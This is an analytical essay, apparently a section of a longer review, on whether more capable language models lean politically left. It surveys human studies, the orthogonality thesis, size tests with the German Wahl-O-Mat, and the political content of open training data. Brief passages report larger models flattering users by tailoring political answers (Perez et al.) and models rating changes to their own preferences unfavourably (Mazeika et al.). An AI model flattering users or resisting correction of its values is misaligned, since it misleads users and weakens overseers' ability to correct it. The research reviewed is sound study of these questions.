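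Edwards and colleagues were surprised that intelligence predicted left-wing economic views in their data, since earlier studies had mostly found the opposite or no relationship. They speculate that intelligent people moved to left-wing parties for social reasons during the 2010s and then adopted their new allies' economic views. Partisans have changed their economic views to match their party's before. Support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% after Richard Nixon introduced them.

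Tobias Edwards said in an interview for Dolan's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* (2024) that how intelligence affects beliefs probably depends on environment and culture. Clever people once disagreed fiercely about the divine right of kings and the correct dress of the clergy, and more recently intellectuals have admired tyrannical regimes.

The link between intelligence and liberal views also depends on the kind of ability. PsyPost's *Verbal IQ predicts political participation and liberal attitudes* describes a study in which verbal ability predicted liberal views about twice as strongly as non-verbal ability did, although both predicted scores on a separate intelligence test equally well. In the meta-analysis by Onraet and colleagues, the correlation with right-wing attitudes was −0.23 for acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, and −0.13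 for solving unfamiliar problems. If reasoning power itself moved people left, the correlation for problem-solving should be at least as strong as the one for acquired knowledge. A possible explanation, which would be a human counterpart of the mixed view, is that verbally able people read more and absorb more of what educated writers in their society think.

### Why the human figures do not carry over to machines

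Even firm evidence that intelligence causes left-leaning values in people would not show that it does so in AI models, because that depends on how the link works. Jedinger and Burger describe three possible mechanisms for economic views. More intelligent people earn more, and so have more to lose from redistribution. They may understand economics better, which could make them friendlier to free markets. And they may have less need for certainty, which would make established rules and hierarchies less attractive. In a 2016 survey of 3,375 Americans, Jedinger and Burger found support for the effects of income and need for certainty. These pushed in opposite directions, which could explain why the overall correlation is so small.

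Some explanations of how intelligence shapes people's politics may not carry over to language models, which have no salary to protect and don't obviously have anything like a need for certainty. A better understanding of economics is the mechanism most likely to carry over, since models learn economics from text, but in people it is supposed to lead to the right. Onraet and colleagues suggest that stereotypes and traditional rules save mental effort, and a small model might rely on shortcuts for a similar reason. This could be tested, but the human data provide no evidence that it is true of models.

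Edwards and colleagues mention another explanation, that intelligence helps people identify and support prestigious beliefs. A model could easily do the same, but its politics would then depend on which beliefs had prestige among the writers and raters it learned from. If so, a capable model trained on the writings of a conservative elite should become conservative.

There is also no agreed way to place a language model on the IQ scale, which ranks a person against other people of a similar age. Almost none of the data comes from people with IQs near 200, and Kemmelmeier's results suggest that the relationship may stop being linear well below that. If it did stay linear, the 0.20 correlation would predict that a person with an IQ of 200, which is 6.7 standard deviations above average, would be about 1.3 standard deviations left of average, or further left than about 91% of people.

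### The historical objection

Hobart's historical objection is to the pleasure of finding that a clever machine agrees with you. People with access to the newest medium have often had much the same experience. In the late 1990s, people who had just got online could read in the magazine Wired that intelligent people were vaguely libertarian and optimistic about technology. In the mid-1920s, people rich enough to own a radio heard how well President Coolidge, a small-government Republican, was managing the economy. The sender of the first telegraph message assumed that its recipient believed in God.

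These messages pointed in different political directions, so they could not all have been right. Educated people in each period could still take the latest technology as confirmation of their views. Agreement is evidence for a view only if it would be less likely if the view were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a new medium's message matches the views of its educated users 90% of the time when those views are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. A match then raises the odds that the views are right by a factor of only 90/80, or about 1.1.

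The objection has limits. Hobart picked the examples, and others fit it less well. The printing press, for instance, helped Martin Luther attack the most powerful institution in Europe. People also wrote every word that radio and the telegraph carried, whereas defenders of the intelligence explanation believe that a capable model can weigh arguments and reject much of what it has read. If models do this, they differ from a radio in an important way. But their agreement with educated opinion doesn't prove that they do, because a model that only repeated its sources would agree too.

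### Whether a better reasoner learns what is right

The best-known challenge to the moral argument is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. The standard example is a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

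The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people sometimes suppose, because it is only about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible. It doesn't imply that all combinations are equally likely, or that machines trained on human writing will end up with random values. If true, it refutes only the claim that intelligence guarantees good values.

Some moral realists, philosophers who think certain moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, reject even this. They compare ethics with mathematics. A superintelligence would surely know that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though no experiment reveals it, and they think it would also come to see that preventing suffering is worthwhile and filling the world with paperclips is not.

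In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung recounts a historical example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazism. Most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria left quickly and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Their intellect seems to have helped these researchers see that Nazi ideology was morally bankrupt.

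The example is weaker than it appears. Many of these researchers were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime dismissed them in 1933, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. The intellectuals Edwards had in mind, who admired other tyrannies, were often very able too.

Research on prejudice tests this more systematically. Across 23 samples with 27,011 participants, Onraet and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.19) between cognitive ability and prejudice. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice*, then asked a representative sample of 5,914 Americans about a wider range of groups. People with higher cognitive ability were less prejudiced against groups they saw as liberal or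 unconventional, but more prejudiced against groups they saw as conservative or conventional. Some of the apparent link between cognitive ability and tolerance therefore came from which groups earlier researchers had asked about.

Philosophers have also debated this using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake and knows that Tuesday is just a name, yet his preference seems irrational. Some realists conclude that a perfect reasoner would give up such a preference, and would give up the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

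But the man's preferences are consistent, so greater skill at logic or prediction would reveal no error in them. Calling him irrational means that he fails to respond to good reasons, and the dispute is about whether intelligence cures that kind of failure. Someone who believes in moral truths can therefore still accept the orthogonality thesis. The comparison with mathematics has a similar weakness. False mathematics eventually produces a contradiction, but many moral outlooks that can't all be true seem to be free of contradiction, so reasoning might lead different minds to different outlooks, depending on where they started.

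A modest form of the premise is still plausible. Better reasoners should be better at noticing when their moral views conflict with one another or rest on false beliefs about the world. A language model is also trained on most of what people have written about ethics. This may give it a more thorough picture of what different groups consider right than any person has, but it doesn't establish which group is correct.

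### Whether moral knowledge would change what it wants

An agent could know what is right and not care. Müller and Cannon, whose objection Dung discusses, think this view underestimates intelligence. They argue that humans can step back from their goals and ask whether those goals are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence should be able to do the same, and we could then expect it to settle on reasonable goals.

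Dung grants nearly all of this. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence that understands morality and can reconsider its goals, as long as it has no reason to change them. Suppose an agent's only final goal is G, and it is deciding whether to keep G or adopt a morally better goal, M. It judges each option by how well it serves G, because G is all it cares about now. If it adopts M, it will work toward M, so G will usually be less well served. Dung's example is a football player who wants his team to win. If he came to want the other team to win, he might change sides and make his current team's victory less likely, so given what he wants now, changing his goal would be a mistake.

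As Dung says, this holds in most situations, but not all. An agent might have reason to change its goals if others would reward it for doing so or shut it down if it refused. But such reasons depend on what the others want, so they could lead the agent away from morality as easily as toward it.

A critic can reply that moral judgments are motivating by nature, so anyone who truly judges an act wrong must feel some pull against it, a view philosophers call moral internalism. Dung considers an objection that combines this view with moral realism, and rejects it. The stronger claim that people act on such judgments also conflicts with everyday experience, since many people believe that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. Critics tend to blame weakness of will, which they say a fully rational machine would not have, but "rational" then means more than "intelligent".

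Dung's reply fits a machine with one fixed goal better than a chatbot, which may have no final goal of its own. A chatbot's values change mostly when its developer trains it, and the model doesn't decide whether to accept the change. Reinforcement learning can reward flattery as effectively as honesty. Dung gives tentative reasons to think the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with similar methods.

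The orthogonality thesis is about goals, but most political opinions also rest partly on factual beliefs. If a more capable model judged the effects of a minimum wage on jobs more accurately, its answer about the policy could change even if its goals stayed the same. Someone who fully accepts the thesis can therefore still expect intelligence to affect political answers.

### Whether moral truth belongs to one side

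A machine that knew every moral truth and acted on all of them would lean left only if those truths matched the positions of today's left. The assumption that they do is the least defended part of the moral argument, and neither Aaronson's example nor the realists' case supports it. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all fought Nazism. Most people who disagree about tax rates still agree that suffering is bad and that people deserve equal respect.

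Moral realists disagree about which moral claims are true. A Catholic philosopher who believes in natural law may hold that abortion is objectively wrong. A utilitarian judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, and may support both generous foreign aid, which the left tends to favor, and free trade, which has had opponents on both sides. Another moral realist may think that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, a view no major party holds.

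What counts as liberal also changes over time. Capital Gains gives the example of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian writer who coined "survival of the fittest" and wanted less regulation. His contemporaries considered him a liberal because he wanted to take power from lazy landlords and give it to energetic capitalists, but today he sounds like a conservative. If moral truths don't change, they can't match both the liberal program of Spencer's day and the one that replaced it. At most, they match one party's program for a while, and perhaps only in one country.

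The best argument for a lasting match between intelligence and left-leaning values is historical. Reformers opposed slavery and demanded votes for women while defenders of tradition resisted them, and nearly everyone now agrees with the reformers. If moral knowledge grows over time, perhaps people who want change are usually closer to the moral truth. But people mostly remember the reforms that lasted. Many American progressives of the early 20th century supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some religious traditionalists opposed it. A fair count would include the reforms that later generations rejected, and it might still favor the reformers, but by a smaller margin.

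### What only models can settle

The moral argument relies on a plausible claim about knowledge, a disputed claim about motivation and a very weak claim about politics. The argument from people is supported by a causal link, but the link is small and depends on the society. Both arguments reach conclusions about how models behave, and those conclusions could be true even if the arguments are weak, because models could move left as they become more capable for reasons no one has yet described.

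A leftward shift in larger models would fit the argument from people, but it would also fit the mixed view if their training text leans left. If the moral argument is right, a capable enough model should reach left-leaning conclusions even from text that argues for the opposite. It should also be harder to train away from those conclusions than a less capable model, and harder to move to the right than to the left. If developers can move equally capable models in either direction with similar effort, any moral truths the models have learned are not determining their politics.

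## Size and political lean: the German election test

Larger language models are usually more capable than smaller ones of the same generation, so researchers often use size as a proxy for capability. If capability by itself moves models to the left, larger versions of a model should lean further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues found this pattern in *Large Means Left* (2025), using a questionnaire that millions of Germans consult before elections.

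### From 38 answers to one score

The Wahl-O-Mat is an online tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Users agree or disagree with political statements, and the tool shows how closely their answers match each party's official positions. The version for the 2025 federal election has 38 statements, including calls for a minimum wage of 15 euros, a return to nuclear power, and an end to Germany's goal of climate neutrality.

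Exler and colleagues put the statements to seven openly available models, in German and in English translation. Four were Meta models, a small and a large version each of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The others were Mistral 7B, a version of DeepSeek R1 and the low-cost American model s1; the last two reason at length before answering. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its number of weights in billions, so Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion. They told each model that it was an honest bot with opinions on political statements, and that it had to answer yes, neutral or no.

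With yes coded as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2, a model's agreement with a party is

alignment = average over the 38 statements of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2)

For each statement, a model earns 1 point if it gives the same answer as the party, half a point if it is neutral where the party said yes or no, and 0 if it gives the opposite answer. A model that matches a party on 20 statements, stays neutral on 8 where the party takes a side, and contradicts it on 10 has an alignment of 24/38, or 63%.

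Exler and colleagues then turned the alignments into a position from left to right. They took the five main parties in the Bundestag, the German parliament, in the order in which they sit, and spaced them evenly from −1 to +1. They imagined a parliament that gives each party seats in proportion to the model's alignment with it, and calculated the average position of those seats:

lean = sum of (position × alignment) / sum of alignments

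For Llama 3 70B in English, the calculation is:

| Party | Position | Alignment (%) | Position × alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | −1 | 78.95 | −78.95 |
| SPD (center-left) | −0.5 | 69.74 | −34.87 |
| Greens (center-left) | 0 | 69.74 | 0 |
| CDU/CSU (center-right) | +0.5 | 38.16 | +19.08 |
| AfD (far right) | +1 | 25.00 | +25.00 |
| Sum | | 281.59 | −69.74 |

Dividing −69.74 by 281.59 gives −0.248, a lean of about 25% to the left. That doesn't mean the model is a quarter of the way to the far left, because even a model that agreed with Die Linke on everything would share some answers with the other parties, and their seats would move its score toward zero. The seating order also puts the Greens at the midpoint, so a model that moved closer only to the Greens would appear to move toward the center.

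### What happened as the models got larger

All seven models leaned left in both languages. The average lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion. Applying the formula to the published alignments gives these scores for the individual models:

| Model | German | English | Mean lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 25% | 24% |
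| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| s1 32B | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The two Llama pairs are the best evidence for an effect of size, because the models in each pair had the same developer and similar training. The lean rose from 11% in the smaller Llama 2 model to 19% in the larger one, and from 13% to 24% in Llama 3.

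The rest of the pattern is weaker. Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, which left it about equally close to every party. Without Mistral, the small models average 12%, only 2 points less than the 32-billion-parameter models. Llama 3 8B scores about the same as DeepSeek R1, which is four times its size.

Size is also hard to separate from the other differences between these models. Both of the largest are Llamas, and both of the medium-sized ones are reasoning models built on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so moving from one size group to the next also changes the developer, the training text and the tuning. The shared Qwen base also undermines the paper's conclusion that a model's country of origin makes no difference, which rests on comparing s1 as an American model with DeepSeek R1 as a Chinese one. Release date matters too, as the Llama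 3 models scored about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size.

With only 38 statements, a few answers can change a model's score substantially. If a statement divides the three parties on the left from the two on the right, a model that switches sides moves its score by almost 3 points. The gap between the small and the large models equals about five such switches. Translating the statements from German into English moved a model's score up or down by 3.5 points on average.

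The lean may also depend on using a questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers on Smartvote, a Swiss tool similar to the Wahl-O-Mat, with their votes on real Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, and less the further right a party was. On the referendums, they agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte and the liberal FDP. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political lean. In the comparison with votes in three European parliaments, however, models sided mostly with the left on concrete motions. A leftward shift on the Wahl-O-Mat may not always appear in other kinds of decision.

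### Why a more consistent model can look further left

Small models tend to answer erratically, and this alone can make them look more centrist. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every model has the same lean L but expresses it only a fraction q of the time, and answers at random the rest of the time. Random answers match all five parties about equally well, so their lean is close to zero. The measured score is then roughly

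score ≈ q × L + (1 − q) × 0 = qL

If every model has the same underlying lean (L = 24%), then a small model that expresses it with reliability q = 0.4 scores about 10%, a medium-sized one with q = 0.6 scores 14%, and a large one with q = 0.9 scores 22%. These scores nearly match the averages in the German test. The values of q are hypothetical, and Exler and colleagues did not measure how consistently their models answered, but we can't tell from their result whether larger models lean further left or express the same lean more reliably.

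Debevc and colleagues measured consistency directly. The rise with size that they found in Gemma 3 also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, where the share of left-leaning economic answers rose from 55% with 4 billion weights to 67% with 32 billion. Answering at random would give 50%.

The larger models were also more consistent when Debevc and colleagues told them to lean right. When playing a right-wing libertarian, the smallest Gemma model gave right-leaning economic answers no more often than chance, while the largest did so 85% of the time. The 12-billion-parameter version had an economic score of −2.7 by default, +6.9 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.4 when playing a Marxist. Greater size therefore seems to help a model express any political position consistently. This fits the mixed view, but it doesn't explain why the models lean left by default.

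### Size and generation in other tests

In a 2022 Anthropic study, Ethan Perez and colleagues compared models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion weights. They had a language model write the test questions, and people then checked a sample. Scott Alexander, who discussed the study on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thought size had a clearer effect on flattery than on the models' opinions.

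To test for flattery, Perez and colleagues put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question. One was a liberal from Chicago who volunteered for progressive campaigns, and another was a conservative hunter from Texas. Both asked whether the model would prefer a larger or a smaller government. The smallest models didn't tailor their answers to the user. Above about 10 billion parameters, models increasingly gave the answer the user would want to hear, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But it is an early example of more capable models answering further left for one user and further right for another.

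More recent tests have mostly found that larger models lean further left. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven models from three families, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the request. The larger models in each family were generally more left-wing and libertarian. The position of the smaller version of Cohere's Aya Expanse varied widely with the language. The version with 32 billion weights was in the left-libertarian quadrant in nearly every language, and its position changed little between languages. This would be expected if the larger model simply answered more consistently.

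Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian followed the pattern less closely. In Turkish, the smaller Aya model was firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant, and the larger one was nearer the center. Inconsistency alone can't explain the smaller model's position, because random answers pull a score toward zero but not past it. A habit of disagreeing might explain part of it. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked "strongly disagree" would score +4.4 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half, and zero on the economic axis. The models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested disagreed slightly more often than they agreed.

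Intelligence also does not easily explain why the same model gives politically different answers in English and in Turkish. A defender of that explanation could reply that models reason less well in Turkish. Under the training explanation, the answers would differ because people who write in Turkish express different opinions, or because the developer did less tuning in that language.

Models can also show a political lean without stating an opinion. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from political news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", and replaced X with the name of each of 1,319 politicians. They asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. The correct label is the same whoever X is, so a model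 that changes its label when the name changes is reacting to the politician.

Across nearly 25 million answers in six languages, models rated sentences more favorably when the sentences named a politician from the left, center-left or center, and less favorably when they named one from the right or far right. This difference was larger in Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B than in their 8- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen 72B's answers also varied less between languages than the smaller Qwen model's.

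The larger models were better at identifying sentiment overall, so greater capability and greater bias went together in this test. But the bias doesn't seem to come from better judgment, because the models became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate when Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones. A likelier cause is knowledge of the politicians. A model can't treat a politician differently from anyone else if it has no information about that politician, and a larger model probably recognizes more names. Elbouanani and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text.

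Larger models can also take up a wider range of political positions. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. The answers of models with 7 or 8 billion weights covered between 14% and 35% of the compass, compared with between 37% and 49% for models with at least 70 billion.

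The researchers then added a political label to each character. "Right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction. On the social axis, it moved the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 by 1.4 points and the 72-billion-parameter version by 6.9. "Left-libertarian" had a less predictable effect, moving three of the four small models to the right on economics but all the large ones to the left. Role-play shows what a model can express, which may differ from what it favors by default. Still, if capability tied a model to left-wing positions, it would be surprising for a two-word label to move the larger models so far right.

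Newer models also tend to lean further left than older ones. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) surveyed ten models on 20 subjects, including abortion, immigration and free speech. The newer model from each developer was more progressive and more collectivist than the older one. But the older Llama model had 3 billion weights and the newer one 70 billion, so that comparison mixes age with size. Newer models have usually also learned from more recent text and had different post-training, either of which could change their politics even if their capability stayed the same.

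### Why large models' preferences grow alike

Larger models also agree more with one another, and not only about politics. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and required them to answer A or B to indicate which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since models may favor an option because of its position.

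From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. The formula is

probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have equal average utilities, the model is equally likely to choose either. If x's average utility is one unit above y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

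The formula fitted larger models better because their choices were more coherent. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the better two models did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the more similar their utilities were. In a separate test, they measured models' preferences over 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages. On a map of the results, the main dimension separated left from right, and most of the AI models were close together. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. But the politicians' positions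 are Llama's guesses, and the similarity among current models doesn't show that models moved left as they grew.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data drives the convergence. Large models form similar beliefs about facts from much the same text, and by analogy they may absorb similar judgments about what is good or bad. The researchers did not test this by training models on different text, and convergence would also be expected if intelligence were the cause.

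Consistency may also play a part, as in the German test. Two models can appear to converge simply because each has become less erratic. If two models have identical preferences, the correlation between their measured utilities will be only 0.5 when random variation accounts for half of the variance in each set, and 0.9 when it accounts for a tenth.

In another of the paper's experiments, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values without changing its size. They trained it toward the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations outside its training. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues don't interpret this as evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

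### The effect of more time to reason

Models of different sizes differ in both knowledge and reasoning ability, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off in some of them. Comparing the same model's answers with reasoning on and off keeps the weights and training text fixed, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether reasoning itself changes a model's political lean.

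Debevc and colleagues made this comparison with four sizes of Qwen 3. With thinking switched on, the models' economic scores on the Political Compass Test were on average 0.33 points further left (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56). Their social scores were on average 0.20 points more libertarian, but one of the four models moved the other way, and the average difference could be due to chance.

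The economic shift is some evidence for the intelligence explanation, but it is small on a 20-point scale, and changing the language of the test often has a larger effect. Thinking was also not the only difference between the two modes, because Debevc and colleagues used the recommended settings for each, which allow different amounts of randomness and text. Their average includes runs in which the models played political characters, so the 0.33-point shift does not measure only the change in the models' default views.

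Thinking also made the scores more stable. The researchers compared results with thinking on and off in 24 combinations of model and assigned character, including "no character". In all 24, the social scores varied less between versions of the test when thinking was on, and the typical spread was 56% of the spread with thinking off. Greater consistency could therefore account for part of the leftward shift, though Debevc and colleagues warn against assuming that thinking only measures an unchanged position more precisely.

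Kour and colleagues found no such gain in stability. They told their ten models either to answer directly, to reason first, or to reason and then reconsider. When asked the same question five times, nine models gave less consistent answers after reasoning. The result may differ from Qwen 3's because Kour and colleagues repeated identical questions, whereas Debevc and colleagues varied the wording, or because Kour and colleagues prompted their models to reason, whereas Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 to reason before answering.

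The effect of reasoning on the strength of opinions also varied by model. The strength scale runs from 0 for neutral to 1 for the strongest possible stance, regardless of which side a model takes. When the models reasoned first, GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen 2.5 72B from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest opinions to begin with, fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested more recent models, though on moral rather than political questions. It compared five leading models with thinking on and off, using an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Overall agreement was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, though this could be a chance result given how many comparisons the researchers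 made. If reasoning led capable models to shared moral truths, we might expect thinking to raise agreement more, at least on the disputed scenarios. A small effect is harder to interpret, because models with similar training could also become more alike when they reason.

The average amount of reasoning in that study ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen 3.5. Researchers can request more reasoning by setting a larger thinking budget, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested whether larger budgets reduce cognitive biases, found that the requested budget is a poor guide to how much a model actually thinks. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, was as strong at the highest level of thinking as with none. A political test that varied only the requested budget could therefore miss an effect of reasoning, because the models might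 not have reasoned any longer.

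## Political content of the training text: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia

If larger models express the politics of their training text more faithfully, the political leaning of that text matters. Outsiders can't check it for most leading models, because the developers disclose little about their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron et al., 2026) therefore studies three models whose training text anyone can download.

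### Three models with published text

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, developed OLMo 3 and publishes the data for every stage of its training. The main pretraining collection is Dolma 3, and a smaller one, Dolmino 3, is for the last part of pretraining. Two further sets are for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 2 largely on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which combines web text with books, scientific papers and code.

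The three models also share few named sources, whereas several other open models reuse parts of OLMo's data. If text that separate teams collected and filtered has the same political lean, one team's filter is unlikely to be the cause. The collections are not fully independent, though, because all three draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of this archive made up more than 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and the first Llama. The closed models behind popular chatbots probably learned from much of the same material.

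### Counting left and right

Trillions of tokens are too many for people to read, so Ceron and colleagues drew large random samples and had language models label each document as left, neutral or right. They instructed the models to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax" for the same tax), agreement with a party's positions, and which facts the document stressed or left out. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labeled every document. The researchers used the left or right label if the other model chose neutral, and Gemma's label if the two models chose opposite sides.

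About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political slant. Most of the others had nothing to do with politics. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents from all the training sets by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, Python exercises, arithmetic problems and cancer research. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training set. The last column of the table gives a rough correction, which is explained below.

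| Training text | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | After correcting for missed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining collections (lowest to highest) | 1.66 to 2.55 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning data | 6.28 | 8.0 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 4.46 | 5.7 |

The post-training data are more one-sided than the pretraining data but contain less political content. The paper gives full counts for the previous generation, OLMo 2, which shows a similar pattern. Of 299,915 pretraining documents, 12,790 leaned left and 4,644 leaned right, about 6% in total. Of 193,447 fine-tuning documents, 2,863 leaned left and 242 leaned right, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, but fewer than 2% of the documents were political.

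The topics of the post-training documents suggest one reason for their stronger lean. Stereotypes, discrimination and respectful language are among the most common topics of the slanted documents in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, but not in Dolma 3. Developers include many examples of how an assistant should respond to offensive or harmful requests, and a labeler could easily read such answers as progressive. This would fit Hagendorff's argument that training for harmlessness also brings left-leaning values, although a list of topics can't show what the developers intended.

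### Why the imbalance may be larger than it looks

The labeling models miss more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues tested them on 2,923 news articles that people had already labeled, mostly political experts with postgraduate degrees. The two models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. These shares are called recall. If they also hold for the training text, then

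true ratio ≈ measured ratio × (0.75 / 0.59) ≈ measured ratio × 1.27

A collection with two documents labeled left-leaning for each one labeled right-leaning would actually have about 2.5. The table's last column multiplies each ratio by the same factor, about 1.25.

The correction ignores neutral documents that the models wrongly labeled left or right. About 95% of the text is neutral, so even a low error rate would produce many false labels, which could change the ratio of left to right a lot. For example, if the models labeled 3,300 documents left and 1,700 right, the ratio would be 1.9. If 1,000 of those labels were mistakes, split evenly between the two sides, the correct labels would number 2,800 and 1,200, and the ratio would rise to 2.3. If all the mistakes were on the left, it would fall to about 1.4. The precision and recall published for Qwen alone imply about 93 false "left" labels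 and 105 false "right" ones on the news test, which is close to even. Web forums and product pages may produce a different mix of errors than news does, so the corrected figures are only estimates.

It is unclear why the models miss left-leaning text. Perhaps they lean left themselves and so label mildly left-wing articles as neutral. If so, their labels would understate the imbalance.

Ceron and colleagues also checked where the slanted documents came from, using 94 news outlets whose politics they had inferred from the human labels. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents from this group. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so they would supply most of the documents even if every outlet supplied the same number. The average left-leaning outlet supplied only about 1.1 to 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. The rest of the imbalance comes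 from the larger number of left-leaning outlets on the list, so its significance depends on whether the list is a fair sample of the news on the web.

### Measuring stances on eight issues

Ceron and colleagues measured the positions of both the training text and the models on each of eight policy issues, because counting left and right documents isn't enough to determine whether models take the same positions as their text.

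For the text, a language model judged whether each document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The score for a collection is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A score of +1 means that every document with a view supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. In OLMo 2's main pretraining collection, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, so the stance is 1,137/1,889, or +0.60. The same calculation on the paper's other counts gives these scores:

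| Policy | Dolma (OLMo 2) | RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | The Pile (Pythia) | Fine-tuning data (OLMo 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.59 | +0.54 | +0.94 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | +0.58 | +0.52 | +0.51 | +0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.36 | +0.37 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
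| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

Ceron and colleagues count support for the first four policies as left-wing and for the last four as right-wing. By that coding, all four collections lean left on all eight issues, but by very different amounts. The pretraining text is almost evenly divided on migration and policing but leans strongly left on the environment.

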